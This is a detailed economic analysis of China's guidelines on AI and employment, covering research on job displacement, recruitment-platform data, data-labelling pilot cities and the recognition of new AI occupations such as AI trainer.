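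The losses fell mainly on people with little education. Employment dropped by 7.2 points among those who had not gone beyond middle school, while there was no significant effect among those with at least a three-year college degree. Employment also fell more among people aged 45 to 59 than among younger workers, and some of the older group retired early. Younger workers were more likely to take technical training.

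This is strong evidence of local harm. The study measures exposure for whole cities, so it counts any jobs that robots created in nearby shops, restaurants and repair firms. These were too few to make up for the losses within six years. The result also holds when the researchers account for changes in trade and foreign investment, or leave the electronics industry out of the exposure measure.

The study does not measure the effect on China as a whole, because it compares more exposed cities with less exposed ones and so misses any benefit that reached all of them equally. If robots made Chinese goods cheaper and this created jobs at the same rate in every city, the comparison would not detect them. The main sample also consists of people already employed in 2010, so it is better at detecting job losses than jobs that went to newcomers, such as young people or rural migrants.

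*Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) brings together mixed results from other countries. In the United States, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people in work by 0.18 to 0.34 percentage points. Another estimate is that each robot displaced about two manufacturing jobs but that local services grew enough to replace them. In Japan, Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito found that cheaper robots raised employment in the industries that bought them, because output grew so much. The General Office hopes for the same outcome in Chinese industry, but it did not occur in the Chinese cities covered by the household survey.

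### Why companies can grow while their industry loses jobs

Studies of individual Chinese companies have found more positive effects of robots on employment. Li and Wang cite Li Lei and colleagues (2021) and Xiao Ting and colleagues (2025), who found that companies that adopted robots often increased their total staff because lower costs and higher productivity increased their market share.

Both results can be true at once. In a hypothetical industry, ten companies each have 100 workers making 100 units a year. One adopts AI, needs 30% less labour per unit, lowers its price and doubles its sales to 200 units, so it now employs 140 people. If 80 of the 100 extra sales come from competitors and only 20 are new demand, the other nine companies need 820 workers instead of 900, and the industry loses 40 jobs. But a researcher who compares companies will find that the one with AI grew by 40% while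 the others shrank by about 9%, and may conclude that AI creates jobs.

Research on AI in listed companies can miss jobs lost at competitors. Wang and Xiu (2025), in *人工智能如何重塑劳动力市场*, used text analysis to measure AI in companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen from 2011 to 2023. They found that AI raised a company's overall employment, increasing demand for highly skilled workers and reducing it for low-skilled ones, partly by expanding the company's product market. Some of that expansion may be new demand, but some is probably business taken from competitors, and the result does not subtract any jobs those competitors lost.

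By contrast, Feng and Qiu (2023), in *人工智能技术创新能拉动企业劳动力需求吗？*, found that AI innovation significantly reduced demand for labour at 385 listed companies between 2016 and 2020. Demand for production workers fell, while demand for technical, financial and administrative staff rose.

The studies may disagree partly because they measure AI adoption differently. Li and Wang warn that patents identify companies that invent AI, many of which sell it to others, and that a company may mention AI in its annual report to impress investors or follow official policy. Neither measure shows whether the company's workers use AI. Companies that adopt AI also tend to be more productive and better managed already, and many of them would have grown anyway. Listed companies are also larger than most. According to Li and Wang, China's national economic census found that about 20% of all firms used AI, so most employers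 were not among the adopters these studies describe.

Both studies find that demand for low-skilled workers declines, whether total employment rises or falls. Chen, Gao and Yu (2024), in *人工智能如何改变企业对劳动力的需求*, similarly found from company job advertisements that AI reduced demand for routine occupations and increased it for non-routine ones, especially in management and technology. AI also led to new kinds of posts, which directly supports the "new tasks" part of the theory, though a displaced production worker could not easily take most of them.

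An American study by Babina, Fedyk, He and Hodson, summarised in *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026), found that companies investing in AI grew faster, mainly by developing new products, and that the growth was concentrated among the larger ones. New products are a better sign for total employment than lower prices, since they are more likely to attract spending that was not already going to competitors, but the concentration among larger companies is less encouraging.

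### What employers have advertised

Job advertisements cover many more employers than stock-market listings do, and they show changes within months. The clearest estimate of a net gain comes from a 2026 paper by Hu Lianyi, Gai Qing'en and Pan Shan, which Li and Wang describe. Hu and colleagues used online advertisements and patents from 2015 to 2021 to divide each occupation's exposure to AI into three parts. They counted tasks that AI learns easily as substitution, tasks that AI has difficulty learning as help for workers, and newly added tasks as job creation. They calculated that AI produced a net increase of about 1.137 million advertised posts between 2016 and 2021, mostly by helping workers and creating tasks.

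That is the best evidence for the official position, but the increase was only 2.6% of the new posts on the platform over those years. The evidence also comes from before companies widely used language models. They then used AI mostly to recognise images and make predictions, and language models now do well at many of the tasks that counted as hard for AI.

Research on the period around ChatGPT's release finds more displacement. *生成式人工智能与企业劳动力需求结构分化* (He Qin and Li Xinyue, 2026) compares job advertisements from 2022 and 2023 across occupations with different exposure to generative AI. Routine occupations shrank considerably more than non-routine ones. The effect was larger in posts that required no experience, in private companies, and in labour-intensive and traditional industries, which are the sectors where task 5 is supposed to add jobs. *大语言模型对劳动力需求的影响* (Liao, Guo and Zhao, 2026) examines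 listed companies' advertisements from the year before and the year after the first Chinese large language models came out. Occupations that work well alongside AI gained a larger share of recruitment, but employers also asked for more education and experience.

In the largest study, *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) collected 752.6 million job advertisements from China's five leading recruitment platforms, covering January 2022 to June 2026. They extracted more than 44,000 distinct tasks from the text and scored each from 0 to 1 for how far a language model could take it over. An occupation's exposure is the average score of its tasks. Food-delivery riders score about 0.15, accountants 0.49 and Java programmers 0.64.

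They then compared advertisements for 962 occupations on the two largest platforms in the last quarter of 2023 with those in the first four months of 2026. More exposed occupations lost a larger part of their share of all advertisements. On average, an occupation's share fell by about 12% relative to that of an occupation with an exposure score 0.1 lower (a slope of −1.33 on a logarithmic scale). The correlation is only −0.25, so many occupations depart from this pattern. Comparing the same months in 2024 and 2026 gives a slightly steeper slope, so seasonal variation does not explain the pattern.

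Chen and colleagues avoid calling this an effect of AI. Sales jobs were among those whose share fell most, and weak consumer demand would have the same result. An occupation can also lose share while advertising more posts than before, if others grow faster.

One of their findings fits poorly with the idea of human-machine collaboration. Almost all of the decline in exposed tasks came from a fall in the number of advertisements for exposed occupations relative to others, and almost none from changes in what those occupations involve. If AI were taking over part of each job and leaving the rest to people, advertisements for the surviving jobs should mention fewer of the tasks that AI can do. So far the advertisements show little sign that companies are redesigning jobs around AI on a large scale, which task 5 asks officials to encourage, though employers may simply be slow to rewrite them.

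The same data suggest that moving producer services into higher-value work would change the tasks workers do and require more of them to hold certificates. Bookkeeping and tax make up 68% of the tasks in advertisements for accountants paid less than 5,000 yuan a month, but 49% for those paid 30,000 to 50,000 yuan, where compliance and data analysis take up more of the job. A bookkeeper whose job disappeared would need a certificate for 52% of posts paying 12,000 to 20,000 yuan, compared with 28% of the lowest-paid posts.

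The evidence is more encouraging for the services half of task 5. Since 2023, advertised work has involved more tasks that require somebody to be present and use their hands. This fits the expectation that jobs in care, catering and tourism will hold up better than office work, although the rise may partly reflect a slump in office hiring unrelated to AI.

PwC's annual report on AI and jobs, *2026全球人工智能就业晴雨表* (2026), covers a longer period. It divides occupations in mainland China into four groups by exposure to AI and indexes each group's job advertisements to 1 in 2018. By 2025 the index had risen to 1.16 for the least exposed group and fallen to 0.53 for the most exposed, figures that, taken alone, suggest severe displacement.

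Two details in the same report weaken that reading. From 2024 to 2025, as companies greatly increased their use of AI, advertisements in the most exposed group rose from 4.4 million to 4.6 million, while those in the less exposed occupations fell. PwC also warns that its Chinese data cover finance, professional services and technology better than the less formal sectors where many low-exposure jobs are. The timing doesn't point to AI in particular either, because advertisements in all four groups, including the least exposed, peaked in 2022. Changes in the property market, technology companies and the recruitment sites themselves could all have contributed to the weakness since then.

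In PwC's worldwide figures, by contrast, the companies most exposed to AI increased their staff by 52%, compared with 36% for the least exposed. The figures don't conflict, because a company can be highly exposed and growing while it advertises fewer posts in its most exposed occupations. A headline about "AI-exposed" jobs is therefore hard to interpret unless it is clear whether it refers to companies or occupations.

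Job counts also don't distinguish between types of job, so they would record no loss if a temporary worker replaced a permanent employee. Liu, Zhang and Tian (2025), in *人工智能、人力资本结构与灵活用工*, analysed job advertisements from 2014 to 2024 and found that a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure to AI raised the share of flexible staff in a company's recruitment by 1.13 percentage points. AI made some tasks simpler and more standard, so companies could give them to cheaper temporary workers and hire fewer low-paid, inexperienced full-time staff.

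Pay can fall too. Li and Wang cite a study by Zhang Yi and Jiang Shan of more than five million part-time job advertisements from July 2022 to June 2023. After ChatGPT appeared, daily pay in the most exposed kinds of gig work, such as translation, design and programming, fell by about 19.9% on average. Pay fell because employers' demand dropped, not because many new workers arrived.

All of these studies rely on job advertisements, which show that an employer wants to hire but not whether it did. The same vacancy can appear many times, and advertisements don't cover dismissals. The recruitment sites also lean towards young, educated, urban workers, as Li and Wang note, so they provide little information about farms or small family restaurants, both of which task 5 covers.

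### Steering AI towards the jobs that need it

The General Office evidently does not expect the market to produce enough jobs by itself, because tasks 6 and 7 contain rules for steering AI. Under task 6, officials are to promote AI first in jobs where workers are scarce or conditions are dangerous. This is the easiest rule to defend. If a mine has 40 vacancies it cannot fill, machines that do the work of 30 people put nobody out of a job.

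Task 6 also calls for caution over the scope, intensity and pace of AI use in labour-intensive industries, to limit the shock to workers. The economics is less clear here. As the table of invented figures shows, a given labour saving lowers prices most in labour-intensive businesses, so rising demand has the best chance of replacing the lost jobs there. But job losses can come well before the gains, as Cai Fang warned, and He Qin and Li Xinyue's finding that hiring fell more in these industries suggests that the extra demand did not arrive quickly in 2023. A slower pace gives demand more time to grow.

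Delaying AI adoption puts jobs at risk in industries that compete abroad. If a Chinese clothing factory holds back while foreign factories adopt AI, it would lose orders to them, as the nine companies lost customers to the tenth, and then have to cut workers. Restaurants and home care face much less foreign competition, so delay is safer there.

In task 7 the General Office wants officials to direct innovation resources, such as research money, towards uses of AI with high potential for creating jobs. Cai Fang made a related argument in *引领人工智能创造更多更高质量就业* (2025). He wrote that productivity can rise without employing fewer people, and that law and policy should influence what inventors aim for. Some modelling supports the idea. Li and Wang describe a simulation by Chen Binkai and colleagues in which subsidies for research on AI that assists workers, along with digital infrastructure and redistribution,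 could reduce the inequality that AI causes. In another model, by Sun Haoning and colleagues, a tax on AI services combined with payments to households did better on efficiency and fairness than restrictions on automation or subsidies for hiring. Both simulations are mainly about how income is shared, so they do not show how many jobs such policies would create.

Task 7 also introduces employment risk assessments. In fields with controls on market entry, officials reviewing an AI project that could cause a large shock to employment must assess that risk as part of the review. In other fields, they are to make assessments based on local conditions. An assessor would need to know how much labour the project saves, how much of the saving it will pass on to customers, how strongly demand will respond and where the extra sales will come from. The applicant can answer the first question and perhaps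 the second. Its own staffing plan would be a poor guide to the rest, because a company that expects to hire 40 more people may take sales from competitors that then cut 80 jobs.

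## How many jobs can the AI industry itself provide?

Official reports on the guidelines give the AI industry's size in yuan and in companies, but not in workers, even though jobs in the industry should be easier to count than the jobs AI adds or removes elsewhere. The most useful official figure covers only data labeling, which employs about 140,000 people in seven pilot cities. Recruitment sites report huge growth in AI vacancies, but much of it starts from a small base, and part of it may only come from companies renaming jobs. All of these numbers are small compared with the number of people looking for work.

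### What task 1 asks of each region

In task 1, as 第一财经 printed it, the General Office encourages eastern China to develop the core AI industry. It wants officials to guide the central and western regions to take on related work that suits local conditions, such as data labelling and smart-device manufacturing. It also wants them to speed up the growth of AI-native firms, which build their products and organisation around AI from the start, and "little giants", which are smaller firms that the government recognises as specialists in a narrow market. Those that qualify can get job-retention loans.

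The three kinds of work employ very different people. Core AI firms, which develop models, chips and software, mostly employ engineers, researchers and product managers. Labelling centres need people who can mark up images or recordings accurately for hours. Device factories need assembly workers and technicians.

Chinese planners commonly use the verb "take on" (承接) for industries that move inland from the coast. When a factory moves from Suzhou to Chongqing, Chongqing gains jobs but China as a whole may not. Friday Harbor (2026), an essay on a University of Washington website, describes a similar pattern in AI, in which labour moves down to local subcontractors, schools and platforms while the value flows back up as better models.

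In western China, the Chongqing government's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026) has 13 numerical indicators, but none for jobs. The number of AI companies is to rise from 392 in 2025 to 1,000 in 2030, and the number of high-quality datasets from 85 to 5,000. The city wants to make AI phones, smart glasses, robots, home appliances and cars, but it also wants 50 AI-run "factories of the future", so its output of devices could grow much faster than its number of assembly workers. Giuntella and colleagues found that employment fell in cities with many robots, which is another reason for caution about job growth.

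### The size of the industry

Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026) put the core AI industry at more than 1.2 trillion yuan (about 179 billion dollars) in 2025, with more than 6,200 companies. The data industry, a wider official category, reached 6.78 trillion yuan and 482,000 companies in the same year, according to MLex's *China to expand data-labeling pilots to 32 more cities* (2026). Neither report includes employment figures for these companies.

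Assumed revenue per employee gives a rough estimate of the core industry's workforce. If the 1.2 trillion yuan is annual revenue and each employee brings in 1 million yuan, the industry employs 1.2 million people, or just under 200 per company. At 2 million yuan per employee, it employs 600,000. Either result is no more than about 0.25% of China's 475 million urban workers. Growth of 20% a year would add 120,000 to 240,000 jobs annually.

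Gong Piming cites a ministry estimate that China lacks more than five million AI professionals. Spread over the AI industry's 6,200 companies, that would be about 800 unfilled posts each. The estimate makes sense only if most of the missing professionals would work outside the industry, for example at banks, hospitals and car makers.

### What the recruitment figures measure

Xinhua's report on the guidelines cites data from Maimai, a networking and recruitment platform. New AI job postings in its "new economy" sectors, meaning industries built on the internet, big data and similar technologies, rose by 789.47% in January to July 2026 from a year earlier. Xinhua did not give the number of postings for either year.

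Jiemian's *China's AI hiring boom sees surge in non-technical roles* reports that more than 1,000 companies had posted 72,000 AI openings on Maimai as of July 2025. If this is the right starting point, the 2026 figure would be about 640,000. However, the two counts may not measure the same thing, because the 72,000 could be the openings live in July rather than all those posted since January. Maimai had also reported a more than tenfold increase for the first seven months of 2025, so the boom started from a very small number of openings.

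In January and February 2026, AI jobs made up 26.23% of new-economy postings on Maimai, up from 2.29% a year earlier, according to China Daily's *Spring recruitment season highlights surging demand for talent in AI roles* (2026). But GMT8 Press' *Pulse* (2026) put the growth in all new-economy postings on the platform at only 12.77%. For every 100 postings in early 2025, there were therefore about 113 in early 2026. AI postings rose from about 2 to 30, while all others fell from about 98 to 83, a drop of about 15%. The decline in other postings offset more than half of the increase in AI postings.

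Companies may have stopped hiring for other roles, or they may have added "AI" to the titles of jobs they would have advertised anyway. Relabelling is plausible because much of the demand is for ordinary software work with new tools. China Daily's *AI acumen a must-have for tech jobs* (2026) reports that 61% of Maimai's new AI postings in the first seven months were for application development, while less than 25% were for work on the underlying technology. A programmer who connects a company's order system to a language model is now called an AI developer, but would probably have been called a software engineer two years ago.

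Other counts show much slower growth, particularly when they cover a whole industry or profession. Zhaopin, another large recruitment site, found that jobs in the AI industry rose by 10.6% in the first half of 2026, according to a news item on Webull (2026). The number of companies recruiting rose by 24.8%, so the average company advertised about 11% fewer jobs than a year before. GMT8 Press' *Zhaopin* (2026) reported growth of around 30% for AI and data engineers. Caixin's *Recruitment Data Suggests AI Has Yet to Hurt Hiring of Coders* (2026) reported that active postings for software engineers on Boss Zhipin, a third site, rose by 10.9% in the first four months.

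| Platform | Postings counted | Period in 2026 | Change on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maimai | AI jobs in the new economy | January–July | +789% |
| Zhaopin | Jobs related to AI agents | Three weeks after Spring Festival | +455% |
| Zhaopin | AI-agent developers | January–June | +244% |
| Zhaopin | AI and data engineers | Report of 16 June | About +30% |
| Maimai | All new-economy jobs | January–February | +12.8% |
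| Boss Zhipin | Software engineers | January–April | +10.9% |
| Zhaopin | All jobs in the AI industry | January–June | +10.6% |

Narrower and newer job categories grow faster. Zhaopin's 455% growth figure is an example. The Shanghai government's *AI agent talent demand surges, lifting graduate R&D pay* (2026) shows that it refers to jobs involving AI agents, just after the release of OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent. China Daily's article on the spring recruitment season gave the same percentage for "AI-related" jobs in general, which makes a three-week surge in demand for one kind of specialist look like a trend across the field.

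### Who can take the core jobs

Judging by pay, Maimai seems to cover mostly the top of the market. Caixin's *脉脉：前7月新经济行业新发AI岗位数量增长790% 平均月薪63160元* (2026) reported average pay of 63,160 yuan a month for the new AI postings. The recruitment site 51job found a median of 25,340 yuan for AI roles over the past year, according to ChinaTechNews' *Artificial Intelligence Job Boom with Rising Salaries and Strict Experience Requirements* (2026). A few very large salaries usually pull an average above the median, but that alone is unlikely to explain why the Maimai figure is two and a half times as high.

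In the same 51job report, more than 40% of AI posts required at least a master's degree and 60% required five to ten years of experience in a particular industry, which is discouraging for beginners. Nearly 70% of the demand was in two coastal regions, the Yangtze River Delta around Shanghai and the Greater Bay Area around Guangzhou and Shenzhen. Task 1's plan for the east therefore mostly describes where the core jobs already are.

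There are some signs that AI jobs are spreading to more cities and smaller companies. Among the ten cities with the most AI postings on Maimai, postings grew fastest in Hefei and Chengdu, which are both inland, and in Suzhou. Companies with fewer than 100 employees increased their AI postings by 1,041%, but still accounted for only about 12% of the total. Companies with more than 1,000 employees accounted for nearly two-thirds.

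Job openings have grown more slowly for new graduates. *AI-related hiring rises as roles expand* (Li, 2026) reported that campus recruitment openings on Maimai grew by 3.56% in the first five months of 2026. The number of graduates grew by about 3.9%, so there were slightly fewer openings per graduate than the year before, despite the AI hiring boom. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, announced its largest internship programme ever, with more than 7,000 places, over 60% of them in AI-centred research and development. The programme is large for one company, but internships are temporary, and China had 12.7 million graduates.

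### Data labelling in inland towns

Labelling is the part of task 1 that could employ people without a master's degree. Workers cut recordings into words and phrases, score a chatbot's answers, or draw boxes around cars and pedestrians in photographs so that a self-driving system can learn to recognise them. The National Data Administration, the government agency for data policy, has backed the industry since 2024 through pilots in seven cities, including Chengdu, Shenyang, Hefei and Changsha. By the end of June 2026, these cities employed about 140,000 people in labelling, according to Xinhua's *China builds around 120,000 high-quality datasets* (2026).

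In August the agency announced a second batch of 32 cities, which it says brings the total to 39 (高, *我国将在32个城市部署第二批数据标注先行先试工作*, 2026). The number of different cities is slightly lower because Changsha is in both batches, the second time for construction machinery. According to 红网's *再获数据标注国家级试点，长沙工程机械产业智能化按下“加速键”* (2026), the new pilots concentrate on specialised industries such as manufacturing, health care and transport, while the first seven covered labelling in general.

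One of the new cities is Xinyu, a steel and lithium town in Jiangxi province. It opened a labelling base with the technology company Baidu in June 2022, and four years later had more than 40 labelling and data-service companies with over 5,000 jobs, according to the local government's account in 新余发布's *全省唯一！新余入选国家第二批数据标注先行先试城市* (2026). If all 32 pilots reached that size, they would employ about 160,000 people, while at the first seven's average of 20,000 they would employ 640,000. Xinyu seems the better guide because the first seven include several provincial capitals. Either total would include some jobs that already exist.

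Local governments pay to attract data-labelling work. In Guizhou, one of China's poorer provinces, companies at one new base get free office space and help with labour costs, and their workers can rent a room for 150 yuan a month, as 赵 and 陈 (2026) report in *万人入行，大山里的标注正“火热”*. The province also gave 1 million yuan to a company whose labelling revenue passed 30 million yuan for the first time, and 3 million to one that passed 100 million. These awards depend on revenue, so a company that replaced half its labellers with software and sold the same amount of data would still qualify.

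Sixth Tone's *Behind China's AI Boom Are Computer Rooms Full of Rural Workers* draws on five years of research by its author and Xia Bingqing of East China Normal University. They studied centres in communities that the government had built for villagers moved down from the mountains. The villagers had lost their land, and young adults were leaving. In 2018 one community persuaded a large technology company to open a centre by offering three years of free space followed by subsidies. In return, the company agreed to give priority to women with little education, middle-aged women and mothers.

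These workers benefit from having jobs close to home and managers who know which of them have to collect a child from school in the afternoon. Technology companies also like the arrangement, because labour is cheap and sensitive data stay in centres they control. But the work resembles a production line, with low pay per item, high staff turnover and eye strain.

Orders are also irregular. When they ran out, centres sent workers to training sessions at the employment bureau, which were in fact basic labelling drills. Each person who signed in received 50 yuan a day, and some could get up to 500 yuan more from poverty-alleviation schemes. These public payments kept workers from leaving before new orders arrived. A centre's headcount can therefore stay steady while the amount of paid work rises and falls, which is a reason to treat figures such as the 140,000 with some care.

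### How many labellers there are, and what they earn

An older estimate is far higher than the official count. Sixth Tone reported that one expert put the number of labellers in China at nearly 2 million around 2022, and that the labelling market was worth 5.08 billion yuan. That is about 2,500 yuan per labeller for the whole year. If the estimate was right at all, most of the 2 million must have done only occasional tasks online.

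We can make a better guess from wages. In 2023 a manager at a data company told Rest of World (*China's AI boom depends on an army of exploited student interns*) that 60% of its annotators were vocational-school students, who worked eight hours a day, six days a week, for 3,000 to 4,000 yuan a month. Their schools kept 600 to 1,000 yuan of that. At 3,500 yuan a month, a market of 5.08 billion yuan could pay for about 120,000 full-time workers, even if all of it went on wages. The market has grown since, and the figure may leave out centres that technology companies run for themselves, but the result is much closer to the official count than to 2 million.

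A second business owner estimated that interns made up 20% to 30% of the national labelling workforce. If the proportion were the same in the pilot cities today, between 28,000 and 42,000 of their 140,000 labellers would be students. Internships that schools arrange, and take a share of, do little to address youth unemployment.

### Expert labelling and robot training

Simple labelling is giving way to work that needs professional knowledge. Platforms run by Alibaba and ByteDance pay teachers, engineers, architects and writers to show an AI system how they would draft legal advice or assess a company's profits, according to Novaknown's *China’s Professionals Are Moonlighting for Their Replacements* (2026). A task can take hours and pays 100 to 500 yuan. The platforms keep broad rights to reuse the material. In June the National Data Administration also called for industry experts to play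 a larger part in labelling.

This work pays better than drawing boxes around cars, but it is piecework, and many of the people who do it already have another occupation. Fortune (2026) interviewed Du Qinchun, a part-time translator in south-western China who was helping train a translation model. The work had raised Du's income, at least for a time, but pay in translation had fallen by more than half over the years. It would be odd to count Du's labelling as a job created by AI without also counting the lost translation income. This kind of work is also out of reach for some other labellers. A mother in a relocation community who was hired because she has little education cannot move on to writing model legal opinions.

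Training robots may offer more work to people without degrees. Language models can learn from text already on the internet, but there is no comparable store of recorded movement and touch. CSET's *Implementation Plan for the Initiative to Promote the Construction of High-Quality Industrial* (2026), a translation of a draft government plan, describes data as a growing bottleneck in China, especially for AI that acts in the physical world. People therefore have to perform tasks such as folding towels or picking up parts while sensors record their movements. Zhou (2026), in *Sensors, head-mounted cameras, recordings*, reports that the industry is mobilising large numbers of people for this.

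At one such centre, in Suqian in northern Jiangsu, staff record vision and motion data with real robots, as pictured in Global Times' *China issues guidelines to boost AI-driven job creation, mitigate employment displacement risks* (2026). Jiangsu is an eastern province, so the work does not follow task 1's regional plan exactly. Neither report gives a national headcount. Demand could grow quickly for a few years, since each new kind of movement needs new recordings. But companies buy the recordings to build robots that can do the same tasks, and robots in use will collect their own data.

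### How far AI labels its own data

Automation of labelling usually begins with a model marking each image and a person correcting its mistakes. If correcting takes a quarter of the time that labelling from scratch did, 35,000 people can do the work of 140,000, and the amount of data to label has to grow fourfold to keep all 140,000 employed. Models can also produce artificial training data, which may need no labellers. Chongqing's plan includes both more capacity for basic labelling and "synthetic data factories", which could replace some of that work.

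There is no national figure for the share of labelling that AI now does. The volume of data labelled in the seven pilot cities rose from more than 85 petabytes in December 2025 (高, 2025, *我国建成高质量数据集超10万个，规模超890PB*) to more than 119 in June 2026. That is an increase of about 40% in half a year, but without a headcount for December it is unclear whether employment kept pace. Petabytes are also a poor measure of labour, because an hour of video takes up far more space than a difficult legal question.

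The best evidence comes from interviews with labellers in a study described by the ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre. All of them said they were getting less work as AI advanced, and that the remaining tasks were harder and took longer. They did not know whether a person or an AI agent was checking their work, and they had little chance to appeal against a bad assessment. The interviews cannot show how much labelling work has disappeared nationally, but they are consistent with the move towards expert tasks, which one would expect if software were taking over the easy ones.

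### The number of people looking for work

Even on generous assumptions, the AI industry can employ only a small share of the people who need jobs. The 140,000 labellers in the pilot cities equal about 1% of the 2026 graduates, or 2.5% of the 5.57 million people drawing unemployment benefit at the end of 2025. Those labelling jobs are also already filled, so openings come only from growth and staff turnover.

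Maimai's 640,000 postings in seven months would equal 5% of the graduating class, if the count is accurate and each posting is a separate job. But if 60% required at least five years of experience, as in 51job's sample, at most about 256,000 would be open to newcomers, equal to 2% of the class. Graduates would compete for those jobs with everyone else who had only a few years of experience, including programmers who had recently lost their jobs.

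AI companies create some work outside the industry, since their well-paid engineers spend money in restaurants and shops and data centres need builders. Most of that demand will arise near the core firms on the coast. Guizhou shows how few jobs the industry itself can provide inland. After a determined effort to attract the industry, the province had just over 10,000 data labellers by December 2025, while its colleges produce more than 53,000 graduates a year in subjects related to big data. Even if all the labelling jobs were vacant, they would employ fewer than one in five of a single year's graduates.

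## What does recognising a new occupation change?

China officially classes data labellers as AI trainers, an occupation the labour ministry added to its national list in 2020. Task 4 of the guidelines calls for more AI occupations and faster recognition of them. Recognition makes it easier to train and test workers, and to subsidise that training and testing, which can help employers fill vacancies. There is little sign that recognition creates vacancies, partly because the ministry recognises an occupation only once a fair number of people already work in it.

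### How a job gets onto the list

In task 4, as 第一财经 printed it, the General Office asks officials to develop new AI occupations, publish standards for them, and expand demand for digital managers, AI engineering technicians and AI trainers. It does not explain how to expand demand, and the tools it names (standards, certificates and professional titles) all affect the supply of qualified people.

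The national list classifies occupations across the economy. The ministry last revised the full list in 2022 and has since added occupations in batches. Each entry has a code, a definition and a set of main tasks. The entry for robot engineers in the ministry's 2022 annex, for example, has nine tasks, from developing control technology to writing standards.

A new entry begins as a proposal. A 2025 notice from Shanghai's human resources bureau sets out the process for skilled trades. A company or individual fills in a form describing the work. A district labour office or the industry's regulator forwards the proposal if it meets the conditions, and a panel of experts assesses it. The city then asks the ministry for its opinion and posts the proposal online. If the ministry agrees and nobody objects, Shanghai can start writing a standard.

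The ministry holds a public consultation before it changes the national list. It proposed 12 occupations in the summer of 2026, according to Xinhua's *China set to unveil 12 new occupations* (2026), and recognised 11 in September.

The occupational standard usually comes later. It describes the work, the knowledge and skill that each grade requires, and how much each part counts in the assessment. The ministry recognised AI engineering technicians in 2019 but published their national standard only in 2021, jointly with the industry ministry. Baidu helped draft it.

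Training schools then build courses on the standard. Guangdong province's training package for AI trainers includes syllabuses, teaching materials and an exam outline, and schools follow it when they teach subsidised courses.

An approved body tests the trainees and issues skill-level certificates to those who pass. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Industry Association is one such body for AI trainers in the city. Candidates must be at least 16 and meet the conditions for their level. Students apply through their college or training school, and individuals can apply in person.

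The system has the least influence over the last step, pay. Nobody needs a certificate to work as an AI trainer, and each employer decides whether to pay certified workers more. Under task 15, officials are to apply a guide to minimum pay for different kinds of skilled workers, but the guide is only for reference. Cities can add their own rewards. Shanghai's 2026 subsidy catalogue includes the AI trainer certificate, and workers in occupations on the city's list of scarce skills can benefit from its policies for recruiting talent.

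### Specialties, certificates and titles

A specialty (工种) is a narrower job within an occupation. News reports sometimes call specialties occupations, which can make the number of new AI occupations look larger than it is. Xinhua's *China recognizes 11 new occupations as new industries create fresh roles* (2026) mentions AI agent developers among the new occupations, but 央视新闻's *11个新职业、23个新工种，正式发布* (2026) lists them among the 23 new specialties. Geopolitechs wrote that the ministry proposed 42 new occupations in May 2025, including a generative AI system tester and a generative AI animation producer, but the ministry had proposed 17 occupations and 42 specialties.

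Skilled workers earn skill-level certificates, which range from level 5 (beginner) to level 1 (highest), by passing tests of theory and practice. Professional titles are ranks for engineers, teachers and other professionals, and reviewers award them based mainly on a candidate's record.

Beijing's directory of professional assessments lists both routes for AI workers. People who research, design and run AI algorithms and systems can apply for an engineering title in AI. Those who use training software to manage data, set parameters and test performance can take the AI trainer certificate.

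Task 4 encourages local governments to add AI-related fields for professional titles and to offer skill-level certification promptly. Beijing had already created professional titles in robotics. According to 环球网's *北京首设机器人专业职称 今年7月启动首次评审* (2026), robotics staff at state and private employers can apply in four fields: core parts, algorithms and software, the design and manufacture of whole machines, and system integration. There are four ranks, starting with assistant engineer. Reviewers look for results such as technical breakthroughs, patents and completed projects. A prize in a national contest can let someone apply for a senior rank without meeting all the usual conditions.

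Beijing scheduled its first robotics review for July 2026, three months before the guidelines, so task 4 mostly encourages cities to use a power they already had. Cities still cannot add occupations to the national list themselves, and Shanghai needs the ministry's consent even to write a standard for a local occupation.

### The three occupations in task 4

| Occupation | Year of recognition | Main duties | Grades | Usual entrants |
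|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital manager (数字化管理师) | 2019 | Moving a company's staffing, workflows and data analysis onto online office platforms | Junior, intermediate, senior | People with a college diploma or degree |
| AI engineering technician (人工智能工程技术人员) | 2019 | Researching, designing, improving and running AI algorithms and systems | Junior, intermediate, senior | People with a technical diploma or degree |
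| AI trainer (人工智能训练师) | 2020 | Preparing data, training and testing models, improving how people interact with them | Levels 5 to 1 | Anyone aged 16 or over who meets the conditions for the level |

None of the three occupations is new. China recognised the most recent, AI trainer, six years before the General Office published the guidelines, and the standard for AI engineering technicians dates from 2021, the year before ChatGPT's release. A digital manager's work does not have to involve AI.

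"AI trainer" covers a wide range of work. Data labelling is at the simple end, and Guangdong has a separate, narrower test for it. Labelling and machine learning make up 60% of the test's theory paper, and the rest is computing, networks and basic statistics. In the practical part, candidates draw boxes around pedestrians, faces and number plates.

At the other end, Shenzhen's 2026 skills contest for AI trainers tests Python programming, image processing, training a model to detect objects, and building AI agents. Contestants must be able to turn raw data into a working AI application without help.

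Office workers who want to use AI well fall in between. In September 2026, places on an AI trainer exam course at a trade-union night school in Shanghai filled as soon as registration opened. The teacher, Wang Li, told 劳动报 (2026), in *人工智能训练师考证培训火爆 工会夜校坐满了学AI的职工*, that the core of the occupation is understanding how AI tools work and applying them to a business, not writing code. Most of the students were between 25 and 50, had jobs and had not studied computing. Beginners start by learning how to ask a chatbot questions.

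A data labeller, a hotel manager who writes good prompts and a programmer could all have studied for the same "AI trainer" certificate. An employer who sees that title on a CV learns little without also knowing the level and who taught the course.

### From course to certificate to job

Xuhui, a Shanghai district with more than 1,500 AI companies, has one of the better-documented certification programmes. Caohejing Talent, a recruitment firm, set it up with AI companies including SenseTime and MiniMax, under the guidance of the district labour bureau. These details come from 上海人力资源和社会保障's *用工显著缺口！徐汇人工智能训练师相关岗位平均薪资提升近50%* (2026), the city labour bureau's own promotional account.

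One of its examples is Wu, a student at the Shanghai Institute of Technology who took the training, passed the exam, received the certificate and then got a job analysing and testing data at a local chip manufacturer. The programme's course follows the national standard, so trainees learn the principles of machine learning and neural networks and use Python to clean data and train small models. The organisers have added newer material on large language models, AI agents and coding with AI.

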